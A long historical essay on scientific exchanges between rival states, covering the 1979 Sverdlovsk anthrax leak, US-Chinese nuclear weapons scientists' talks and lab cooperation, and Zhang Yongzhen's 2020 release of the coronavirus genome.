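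Sverdlov gave the usual argument for such meetings. He said that if he were in frequent contact with Alexander Rich, an American delegate, he could discount an accusation that Rich was developing biological weapons. But Western biochemists had been in frequent contact with Ovchinnikov for years. Scientists may vouch sincerely for a colleague who is deceiving them, or for a government that has told them nothing.

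The later meetings were more technical. In Washington in May 1988, the Soviet delegates toured part of the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases (National Academy of Sciences, 1988). One of them admitted that Soviet statistics on epidemics had been suppressed and distorted. In London in April 1989, the American vaccine expert Alexis Shelokov said that a serious inspection would require floor plans, records of laboratory infections, a list of sites with fermentation tanks or aerosol chambers, and interviews with employees at every level (National Academy of Sciences, 1989).

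In October 1989 the Americans visited the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, after the chief of the General Staff gave permission at the last minute. The director said they were the first foreigners to visit. He told them that his institute did no classified work and produced nothing in large quantities, and the equipment they saw was fairly primitive. They learned that its researchers had tried aerosol vaccines on people, but their hosts would not share the data until the US Army's laboratory agreed to collaborate. The day before, a colonel from the institute had objected that an American proposal to limit stocks of dangerous microbes was too lax, because he estimated it would allow 500 tons of anthrax.

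The director may well have told the truth about his own institute. But the Soviet side had chosen which building to show, and Leningrad also had the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, which belonged to Biopreparat. The National Academy of Sciences report on the October meeting and visit does not mention Biopreparat.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

That same month Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, defected to Britain. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe his institute as one of Biopreparat's four major research centres. Pasechnik revealed that the programme was about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Alibek, who had also run one of the largest production plants, confirmed this after he defected to the United States in 1992. Both men knew the programme from the inside, but had to leave their country to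 describe it.

Soviet leaders knew about the biological weapons programme and chose to keep hiding it. In July 1989 the head of Biopreparat, Yuri Kalinin, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. He said that the same result cost $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. An official's notes of this appear in slides by David Hoffman on the website of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Kremlin documents at the National Security Archive show that officials decided to continue the concealment after Pasechnik's defection. In June 1990 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev with what her government knew. He replied that "we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction".

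### How the wind gave away the source

Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He offered only this testimony, without details, and the chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

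Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of victims. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports the 77 cases they identified this way, 66 of them fatal.

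The interviewers asked where each patient had been in the first week of April 1979. The team could map 66 of the patients, placing most daytime workers at their workplaces and most of the others at their homes. Sixty fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military microbiology site, to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April.

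The team used airport weather records to work out the date. The strip lay along a compass bearing of about 330 degrees, so they looked for a wind from that direction. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first human illnesses, on 4 April, such a wind blew only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It appeared in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, including Kashino, up to 50 kilometres away, and tainted meat would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind.

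A Russian critic objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have done the most harm right beside it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a drifting cloud gets thinner but also wider, so it reaches more people. In their model, the dose along the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four.

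They also estimated how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers at a pipe shop 2.8 kilometres downwind fell victim. If a dose of 8,000 spores would kill half of all people, and people vary in resistance as much as monkeys did in a large experiment, then a dose of nine would kill 2 percent. In the model, each worker at the pipe shop breathed in about one of every 440 million spores released, so a dose of nine implies a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Different assumptions gave a release 150 times larger, but still less than a gram.

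The autopsies also contradicted the meat story. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had notes and tissue samples from 1979. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported that these showed the victims had inhaled the spores. Scientists have since recovered the bacterium's genome from the tissue, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The 1994 study could not establish what had gone wrong at Compound 19, but a later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attributes the release to workers who removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it.

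The seismologists in Kazakhstan had their own recordings, so they did not have to rely on a Soviet colleague's statement about the size of an explosion. Until 1992, the Americans who studied Sverdlovsk had no measurements of their own and relied on statements and exhibits that their hosts had selected. The wind readings were in an archive in Boulder, Colorado, but they were of little use until someone could ask the families where the victims had worked.

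### In defence of the scientists who engaged

Meselson and Lederberg were wrong to attribute the epidemic to contaminated meat, and their support made a Soviet cover-up more credible while the weapons programme was still running. Lederberg advised the US government to stop citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation, though the accusation was true. The damage was limited because the Reagan administration never accepted the Soviet account.

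They had some reason to distrust the administration. It had also accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a poison known as "yellow rain", and Meselson had helped to show that the samples were bee droppings. Early reports of an explosion and a thousand deaths in Sverdlovsk were unreliable too. The doctors, by contrast, got many facts right. They gave the correct date for the first cases, described a cluster at a ceramics factory that later turned out to lie inside the strip, and reported 64 deaths, close to the 66 identified in the 1994 study. But their explanation of how the victims had caught the disease was false. Some of the doctors may not have known this. Yampolskaya told Lederberg she had learned almost nothing about the epidemiology until she heard a colleague explain it to Meselson.

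Both Americans also wanted access to Soviet facilities, as well as conversation. Lederberg considered the epidemic less important than what the military site was doing, and suggested asking for an inspection as a test of Soviet openness. Meselson wanted both countries to open their declared laboratories to each other's scientists. They would have done better to withhold judgement on the epidemic until they had such access. When Meselson finally got his own evidence, he publicly reversed his position. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes him calling the evidence "definitive proof".

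Some of that access came through the earlier contacts. Yampolskaya and Shelokov both co-authored the 1994 study. Aleksei Yablokov, a Soviet delegate at the 1988 Washington meeting, was advising Yeltsin on ecology and health by 1992 and wrote the team's letters of introduction. Even Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister during the outbreak and had presented the meat story on the American tour, gave the team documents on the dead livestock. Russian newspapers had been printing local doctors' doubts since 1990, so the meat story would probably have been discredited even without the Americans, though perhaps nobody would have established the day and place of the leak.

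## China's nuclear weapons scientists and their American counterparts

China sent the people who had built its bombs to its first talks with CISAC. CISAC's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing on 23 May 1988. They included Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of the country's nuclear tests. When Panofsky first saw the list of names, he called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary. By contrast, most of the Soviet scientists who discussed biological weapons with Americans in the 1980s either knew little about their country's programme or hid what they knew.

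CISAC and its Chinese counterparts kept meeting for decades. A parallel exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories progressed to joint technical work but collapsed in 1999.

### A bomb builder's interest in arms control

Zhu Guangya, the defence official who controlled the talks from behind the scenes, first went to America in 1946 to learn how to make an atomic bomb. China's Nationalist government sent him with a handful of other gifted students, including the physicist T. D. Lee. The plan failed because the United States kept its bomb research secret. Zhu took a doctorate in nuclear physics at the University of Michigan, went home in 1950, after the Communists had taken power, and became the chief organiser of China's bomb project. Lee stayed in the United States and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1957.

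In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu for a report on the new Limited Test Ban Treaty. Zhu titled his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, which the treaty allowed. China had yet to explode its first bomb and would have to do so in the open air. He concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop China from getting the bomb. This claim had some basis, since Wang notes that President Kennedy hoped the ban might stop China. Zhu recommended that China quickly learn to test underground, because such tests were easier to hide, spread less fallout and gave data that explosions in the air did not.

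Arms control next affected Zhu's work in 1986, when Deng Xiaoping, under international pressure, overruled the weapons programme and ended Chinese testing in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues saw that foreign politics could suddenly change their work. They also expected the United States to push soon for a ban on all tests, since American warhead designs were close to the theoretical limit, and they persuaded their government to speed up underground testing. Zhu therefore had a professional reason to listen to well-connected Americans, who could tell him what was coming. Wang thinks the Chinese scientists may also have wanted arms control for its own sake.

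### Thirty hosts and one guest

The Chinese government welcomed Panofsky because he was its official adviser on the Beijing Electron–Positron Collider, a machine for basic research. It had appointed him on Lee's recommendation, and he came to Beijing that May partly to check on the collider's progress. Frank Press, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had arranged the arms control meeting with Zhou Guangzhao, who headed the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had once worked on nuclear weapons. The only other American in the room was an undergraduate studying in Nanjing, who had come to take notes.

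The Chinese participants wanted to know how CISAC worked. One asked who funded it, and Panofsky said private foundations. Another asked whether its advice influenced the American government, and he said he could not be certain. They also argued with Panofsky about reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. He distrusted any country that wanted to reprocess fuel, because the process cost too much to make sense for electricity and was a step towards a bomb. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on China's bombs, disagreed, and later said that Panofsky also wanted to protect the market for American fuel.

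Panofsky criticised his government's nuclear doctrine and said cutting the arsenal by three quarters would make little difference. Several Chinese speakers explained their government's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and its refusal to join negotiations until the superpowers had made deep cuts. None directly questioned any part of Chinese policy. Some may have agreed with it, since Panofsky himself hoped the United States would adopt a no-first-use pledge. But when only one side's scientists can safely disagree with their government, nobody can tell which scientists on the other side sincerely agree with theirs.

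One of the Chinese participants raised this difficulty himself. He said that China had no private foundations to pay for such work, and that if the government paid, "we will not be speaking as independent scientists and you wouldn't want that". Panofsky replied that he had met the same problem with the Soviet Academy, and that informal talks were still worth having if both sides briefed their governments afterwards.

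Zhou Guangzhao ended the day by calling for more discussions, but approving them was up to Zhu, who had not attended. Zhu had declined Lee's invitation to join that afternoon, saying he was busy, so Lee arranged a lunch for the next day. Panofsky was a little worried about going over Zhou's head, but he went. Zhu told him that setting up a committee like CISAC in China was politically sensitive, and added, "I will do my best." Lee also vouched for Panofsky in a letter to Nie Rongzhen, an elderly marshal who still had influence over nuclear policy. He praised Panofsky's years of help with the collider and mentioned that Panofsky had once come to work in Beijing three months after heart surgery. The trust that led to the talks came from an old student friendship and from work unrelated to weapons.

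### Zhu's instructions and Hu Side's physics

By October 1988 Zhu had his clearance from the Central Military Commission. A CISAC delegation met six Chinese specialists on 7 and 8 October at a Beijing association for people who had studied in the West. Zhu again stayed away and, without the Americans' knowledge, used nightly reports from his team to steer it. At the closing banquet, Panofsky sat next to Zhu and began to summarise the talks, but noticed that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

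The State Department briefed the American delegation before it left, and the ambassador in Beijing, Winston Lord, warned Panofsky that the hosts might fill the time with prepared papers to avoid discussion. The hosts did bring many papers, and Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found their proposals "fairly idealistic". For instance, they called on the two superpowers to negotiate a ban on weapons in space, without going into how it would work. May was not surprised, because in his experience such talks became specific only after a few preliminary meetings.

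Hu Side, a leader of the institute that did theoretical work on Chinese warheads, told the Americans that a threshold ban would achieve little. Such a ban would set a much lower limit for underground tests than the 150 kilotons of the 1974 treaty. In a hydrogen bomb, a small fission bomb called the primary ignites a much larger second stage. According to May's notes, Hu said that the primary was the main problem for a designer and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons. A 10-kiloton limit would therefore still let designers test the part they most needed to test, and even a 1-kiloton limit would permit experiments. He thought the superpowers should instead limit the number of tests to between one and three a year.

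Hu's physics made sense, but a limit on numbers also suited China. It carried out about 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, or roughly 1.4 a year, so a quota at that level would hardly have restricted it. The United States carried out more than a thousand. Another Chinese scientist had already said in May that his country preferred a quota to a threshold or a complete ban, because it still needed tests to check that its weapons worked. When Panofsky passed this on from the talks to the American embassy in Beijing, Lord and his staff said they had never heard of such a proposal.

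China's official position was that it would join arms control negotiations only after the superpowers made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In several private conversations on the last day, Panofsky and his colleagues heard that this position had softened significantly. A government can suggest a concession privately and deny it later, but the Americans could not tell whether the hint came from Zhu, from someone above him, or from a few scientists who hoped it was true.

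### The break after Tiananmen and a new profession

In June 1989 the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, and the US National Academy suspended its exchanges with China. The next meetings, planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990, apparently never happened.

In September 1990 Zhu held a meeting in the defence science commission to expand its arms control staff. He also helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics, with its own students. The Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control formed in 1991 as CISAC's counterpart, with Zhu as chairman. The defence commission sponsored it at first and a nominally non-governmental peace association did so later, but the group's members were all government employees. Zhu chose not to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research.

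The talks resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California. Zhu attended in person, on his first visit to the United States since 1950, and told the meeting that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. Wang concludes from this that Zhu had turned from a bomb maker into an advocate of arms control. The speech is weak evidence for that, because Zhu also recommended that all nuclear powers pledge no first use, which was his government's policy. A paper he co-wrote in 1992 is stronger evidence. It argued that scientists should evaluate new weapons independently of the enthusiasm around them, because scientists could often show decision-makers that countermeasures would make a weapon pointless. American scientists had used much the same argument against their own country's missile defences.

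The new profession outlasted its founders. In 1994 the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker met Sun Xiangli, a master's student at Hu's institute. She later worked at Stanford University as a visitor, then directed arms control research at the strategic studies centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) counts her among the leading experts on Chinese nuclear policy. In 2008 the two groups published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear terms, which was modest but useful because delegates had often used the same words for different things.

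Training specialists does not necessarily convince their government. Thirty-two years after the first meeting, Zhao (2020) found in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* that Chinese policy experts were still much more sceptical of arms control than Americans. He attributed this partly to their inexperience in negotiating and carrying out agreements. Many of these experts also worried that inspections would miss cheating by the more advanced country while helping it to spy.

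### The treaties of 1992 and 1996

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by showing his Chinese colleagues that "peaceful" nuclear explosions were not worth their cost. But Chinese diplomats kept defending such explosions in the test ban negotiations until June 1996, which fits poorly with his account. Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, listed China's signing of the test ban among the talks' important achievements.

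When the United States moved towards a complete test ban in 1992, as Zhu had expected, he and other scientists persuaded the Chinese government to start a second accelerated series of tests. These helped to perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads. China held the last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a few hours later that it would stop testing. It thus accepted a ban once it had most of what it needed, which is roughly what Zhu had accused the superpowers of doing in 1963. Contact with Americans may have helped his designers judge how much time they had left to test.

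The Chinese scientists were open about this plan. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a vice president of the weapons academy who had taken part in the 1988 talks, told Hecker that China would certainly sign the test ban, but not before a few more tests. Both statements proved true. The talks probably did more to prepare China for the treaty than to persuade it to sign. By the time the treaty was ready, the weapons establishment had people who understood what it would require and could tell the leadership that the arsenal would survive it.

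### Inside the weapons laboratories

Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, was a second route to the Chinese weapons scientists. In 1964 he had worked in Copenhagen with Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 with a Chinese delegation. In 1982 he arranged for the laboratory's former director, Harold Agnew, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, where no Westerner had been before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for colleagues who wanted to measure Chinese tests more accurately. Yang had worked on the weapons programme himself, but this became widely known only long afterwards.

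Both sides knew that these visits were also a way to gather intelligence. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in June 1990 analyzed foreign weapons for a living. The Chinese knew this, Hecker writes, but let the group in anyway. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the American test site in Nevada in 1994, the US Department of Energy refused.

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, went to China twice in 1994. Before the second trip, Yang faxed him advice. Hecker could deal directly with Hu Side, who now ran the weapons academy, if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the defence commission in Beijing if he came as an official, and there should be "no mixing". Hecker found that Hu could approve foreign visits on his own signature, but needed permission from above if foreign officials took part. So a visit called scientific needed only Hu's approval.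 In 1988, by contrast, Zhu had needed the Central Military Commission's consent just to open the talks.

The hosts in Mianyang, the academy's main site in Sichuan, were candid and even discussed Tiananmen. But they did not mention that their academy was about to conduct a nuclear test at Lop Nur, which it did on 7 October, during the week of the visit. The guests could not tell what their hosts were withholding, and Hecker learned of the test later.

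Hecker's main worry was safety. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point. The Chinese showed interest in working on such problems, but they most wanted to collaborate on basic science, such as lasers and the behaviour of materials under shock. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related matters.

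In July 1994 the State Department approved a programme of cooperation between the two countries' nuclear weapons scientists, but limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards for nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The high point was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where American laboratories supplied sensors and computers to show Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

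### The Cox Report

That same year a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, began to investigate whether American companies had passed missile technology to China. In October it extended its investigation to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

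The New York Times reported on 6 March 1999 that the secrets had come from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but not with giving them to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who ran the laboratory for much of that time and has an interest in defending it, thinks Lee's security violations were egregious but that nobody has proved Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

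A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which included Garwin, reached the more measured conclusion that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought the information was more likely to have informed Chinese designs than to have let China copy American ones. It also thought that contacts between the laboratories could be useful for safety and non-proliferation, but Congress ignored this.

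Hecker's account supports a stronger criticism of the exchanges than theft. He believes that Chinese visitors came mainly to learn how American laboratories organised research, and that the academy later rebuilt itself on the American model to maintain its weapons without testing. If so, contacts that the Americans justified on safety grounds may also have helped China run a stronger weapons laboratory. Hecker still thinks cooperation was right, and regrets that Americans lost a rare view inside the Chinese programme. He also notes that descriptions of the American approach were widely available in open literature, and that scientists who had trained in the West brought home an understanding of how American institutions worked.

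The Chinese government broke off all contact with the US Energy Department's laboratories. Chinese media spread the accusations, the public largely believed them, and the pioneers of the bomb programme who had welcomed the Americans were ridiculed, sometimes by their own families. The government tried to help by giving them medals at a gala. When Hecker proposed resuming cooperation in 2004, Hu was in favour, but General Qian Shaojun, a senior official of the weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

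CISAC's talks with the Chinese group continued after 1999 because they went through the academies and involved no equipment or laboratory visits. Practical cooperation resumed only with China's civilian nuclear institutes. American experts helped to secure radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 a joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing. Hecker believes that the military sites also benefited, by learning from the civilian ones, but he concedes that Americans no longer had the direct contact that could confirm it. The Chinese weapons academy lost its American partners but kept up the cooperation with Russian weapons laboratories that it had begun in the early 1990s.

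Even the civilian work has since lost official backing. Rivalry between the two countries has derailed government engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Experts still met unofficially at the training centre on 28 and 29 July 2026.

### Permissive action links: sharing an idea and sharing a technique

During Agnew's trip to Lop Nur, the Chinese specialists asked him for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. These locks protect everyone, including the owner's enemies, from a rogue officer or a thief. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He considered the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker's group suspected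 that the Chinese had got help with the locks from Russia instead.

The United States had been more forthcoming about these locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great-power rivalry, compared American sharing of nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including cases where it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his finding that success depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Sharing complex methods requires close technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information, so it also requires a high degree of trust.

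A lock on a nuclear weapon keeps it from going off without a code held by a higher authority. A competent engineer who hears this idea can design his own version, and telling him reveals nothing about American circuits. A lock that a skilled thief cannot bypass is much harder to make, and an adviser helping with one would need to know how the other country's warhead works and would come away knowing how to defeat its lock. The Chinese evidently knew the basic idea by 1982, since they were asking for help with the technology. That help depended on trust, and the two countries had established diplomatic relations only three years earlier.

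Accounting for nuclear material also requires people on site, because the sensors, records and guards have to suit the particular plant. American and Russian weapons scientists did this work together in the 1990s, when both governments feared that material would go missing after the Soviet collapse. The programme with China had produced one large demonstration at a civilian site before the Cox Report ended it.

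RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case of the locks to AI. It treats a record of contact between experts as critical to later cooperation, but warns that technical help with making Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It therefore suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting, which require less trust because people can describe them without revealing a model's inner workings. The experience of the weapons laboratories points to a drawback of this approach, because Washington confined that programme to subjects it considered safe, and only about one in two hundred of Hu Side's staff worked on those subjects day to day.

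## Zhang Yongzhen and the release of the coronavirus genome

On 11 January 2020, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague in Australia publish the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Eight days earlier, China's health authorities had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus. Unlike the Chinese weapons designers, who got their superiors' approval before meeting Americans, Zhang acted without approval.

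The genome is the virus's complete genetic code, a string of about 30,000 letters. Several other Chinese laboratories had it before Zhang did.

### Who had the genome, and when

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed pneumonia patients who were not responding to the usual treatment. On 24 December Wuhan Central Hospital took lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman who worked at the city's seafood market and sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. Three days later the company had sequenced most of the genome of a new coronavirus that closely resembled the SARS virus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The company phoned the hospital instead of sending back its results, according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese finance magazine Caixin.

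Vision Medicals also shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state body. On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at one of the academy's institutes, uploaded a nearly complete genome to GenBank, the US government's public database of genetic sequences. GenBank gave it a routine technical check, asked her three days later to resubmit it with more details, and got no reply. Its system deleted the submission on 16 January. Mueller's *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* reports that the upload became public only four years later, when Republicans in the US House of Representatives released documents about it. The Republicans concluded, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, that nobody could trust data from the Chinese Communist Party. But the documents also show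 that a scientist at a Chinese state institute tried to publish the genome before the government had announced an outbreak, and that nobody at GenBank noticed what she had sent.

The authorities then began to restrict the laboratories. On 1 January a provincial health official told a genomics company by phone to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On 3 January the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, ordered laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them. Nobody could release "any relevant information to the outside world" without authorisation, according to a machine translation in *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, by the American campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

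The order cited biosafety, and Chinese law already required official approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses. Some people told reporters that professional rivalry was also a major reason. The Associated Press's *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) reports that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) promoted staff for publishing in prestigious journals. China CDC researchers allegedly wanted to publish their own papers first.

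A sample from Wuhan Central Hospital reached Zhang's laboratory at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center at about 1:30 p.m. on the day of the order. Zhang was a China CDC scientist who ran the laboratory under an agreement with the centre. His team worked through two nights and had sequenced the whole genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January, as he recalled in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*.

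| Laboratory | Had the genome | Published it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals | Most of it by 27 December | Not before 11 January |
| Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | Nearly all by 28 December | 12 January |
| BGI, a large genomics company | By 29 December | Not before 11 January |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | By 2 January | 12 January |
| China CDC | 3 January | 12 January (disputed) |
| Zhang's laboratory | 5 January | 11 January |

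### From private warning to publication

Zhang first went through official channels. On 5 January he told the Shanghai and national health commissions that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air, and his centre recommended precautions in public places. The next day China CDC raised its emergency level, but kept this secret even from many of its own staff. Zhang repeated his warning to senior health officials over dinner in Wuhan on 8 January. On 9 January, after the Wall Street Journal had reported that the cause was a new coronavirus, the government confirmed it but still did not release the genome.

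Zhang had also uploaded the genome to GenBank on 5 January, in breach of the order, and it was awaiting review there. He was writing a paper about the genome with Edward Holmes, a University of Sydney virologist he had worked with since 2012. Zimmer (2022), in a New York Times profile of Holmes, reports that the two had found more than 2,000 new virus species and had searched for viruses in pneumonia patients at the same Wuhan hospital.

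Holmes did not have the genome itself. On 11 January he phoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai for Beijing, and asked to release the genome. Zhang asked for a minute to think, then agreed. AusDoc's *Professor Eddie Holmes* reports that Zhang told an employee in Shanghai to email the file to Sydney. Holmes posted it on virological.org, a forum run by the evolutionary biologist Andrew Rambaut. Holmes told Powell, in *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*, that he posted it 52 minutes after receiving it. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, China CDC and the Wuhan Institute of Virology prepared their own sequences overnight and published them on 12 January.

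They used GISAID, a database for sharing virus genomes, whose managers dispute this order of events. GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) states that China CDC's genomes were available there shortly after midnight on 10 January, a day before Holmes's post. Zimmer accepts this. But Quartz, summarising an investigation by the journal Science, reports that although the database lists a submission on 10 January, there is no other online trace of it until 12 January. China CDC may have submitted genomes on the 10th that outsiders could not see until later. The dispute has continued, and Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) accuses GISAID of rewriting history. Whichever date is right, many researchers first saw the genome through Holmes's post.

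### What the genome made possible

The usual laboratory test for a virus looks for short stretches of its genetic code, so designing one requires knowing the sequence. Within a week of the release, several Chinese companies announced test kits, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*.

The release also let Thailand confirm a case. On 8 January, airport officers there had stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan. By the next day, Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a researcher at Chulalongkorn University, had part of the virus's sequence. She found no match for it because China had published nothing, so she could not show that it was the Wuhan virus. When Zhang's genome appeared, it matched her sequence completely, and Thailand informed the World Health Organization the same day.

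Vaccine designers could start work too. The Moderna vaccine gives human cells the genetic instructions for the virus's spike protein, and designers can copy those instructions from a file without a sample of the virus. Jason McLellan, a structural biologist who worked on the technology behind the vaccine, told Zimmer that he had felt like a runner waiting for the starter's pistol and that Holmes's post was the signal to start.

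Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, thinks work on vaccines could have started two weeks earlier if GenBank had published Ren's upload. The effect on the outbreak is harder to estimate. About 600 people caught the virus in the week after all three state laboratories had full sequences, roughly tripling the total, but many of them would have caught it anyway. The genome showed that the virus was related to SARS, but not how easily it spread. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that people were infecting each other, and that delay probably caused more deaths than withholding the genome. A study cited by TIME estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases if it had imposed its lockdown measures a week earlier.

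Some scientists defend the wait. Dale Fisher, an infectious disease specialist who visited China for the World Health Organization, called it "appropriate verification". Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed the bacterium chlamydia for SARS in 2003, and finding a new virus in a patient does not prove that it caused the illness. But three state laboratories had the sequence independently by 5 January, and all three published within about a day of Zhang's release, so checking can hardly have been the main obstacle by then.

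### What happened to Zhang

On 12 January the Shanghai Health Commission ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", a term that implies wrongdoing. The commission gave no reason, and the laboratory had passed its annual inspection a week earlier. A source at the centre told the South China Morning Post that the centre had asked four times for permission to reopen the laboratory and received no answer.

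Zhang told Nature in 2020 that the order only required him to update biosafety protocols after moving equipment. He also denied that the laboratory had been closed for long, and a colleague said the team screened more than 30,000 samples between late January and April. As a scientist working in China, Zhang had good reason to be tactful, but that much screening suggests the laboratory soon reopened.

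Zhang was angrier in private. "They used their official power against me and our colleagues," he wrote in an email quoted in the Associated Press's *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024). The article dates the closure to 6 January, the day after his memo to the authorities, but the agency's earlier investigation put it after the release. There may have been more than one order. If the earlier date is right, officials first punished Zhang for warning them in private.

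Think Global Health, an online magazine, gives the fullest account of what followed. On the day of the rectification order, Wuhan's disease control centre ended about ten years of cooperation with Zhang and withdrew from a national virus survey he led. China CDC then held up the survey's proposal for more than two months. Zhang left China CDC in September 2020, after 19 years. *This Chinese virologist shared crucial Covid-19 data. Then his research hit hurdles* quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that the agency had forced him out.

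The Shanghai centre asked for his transfer in February 2020 and made him director of a new institute that October. But it never completed his hiring, so he had no medical insurance for two years and had to postpone an operation. His team says that after a new director arrived in 2021, the centre stopped his pay for several months and restricted his research funds. He co-authored 18 papers in 2020, but only three in 2021.

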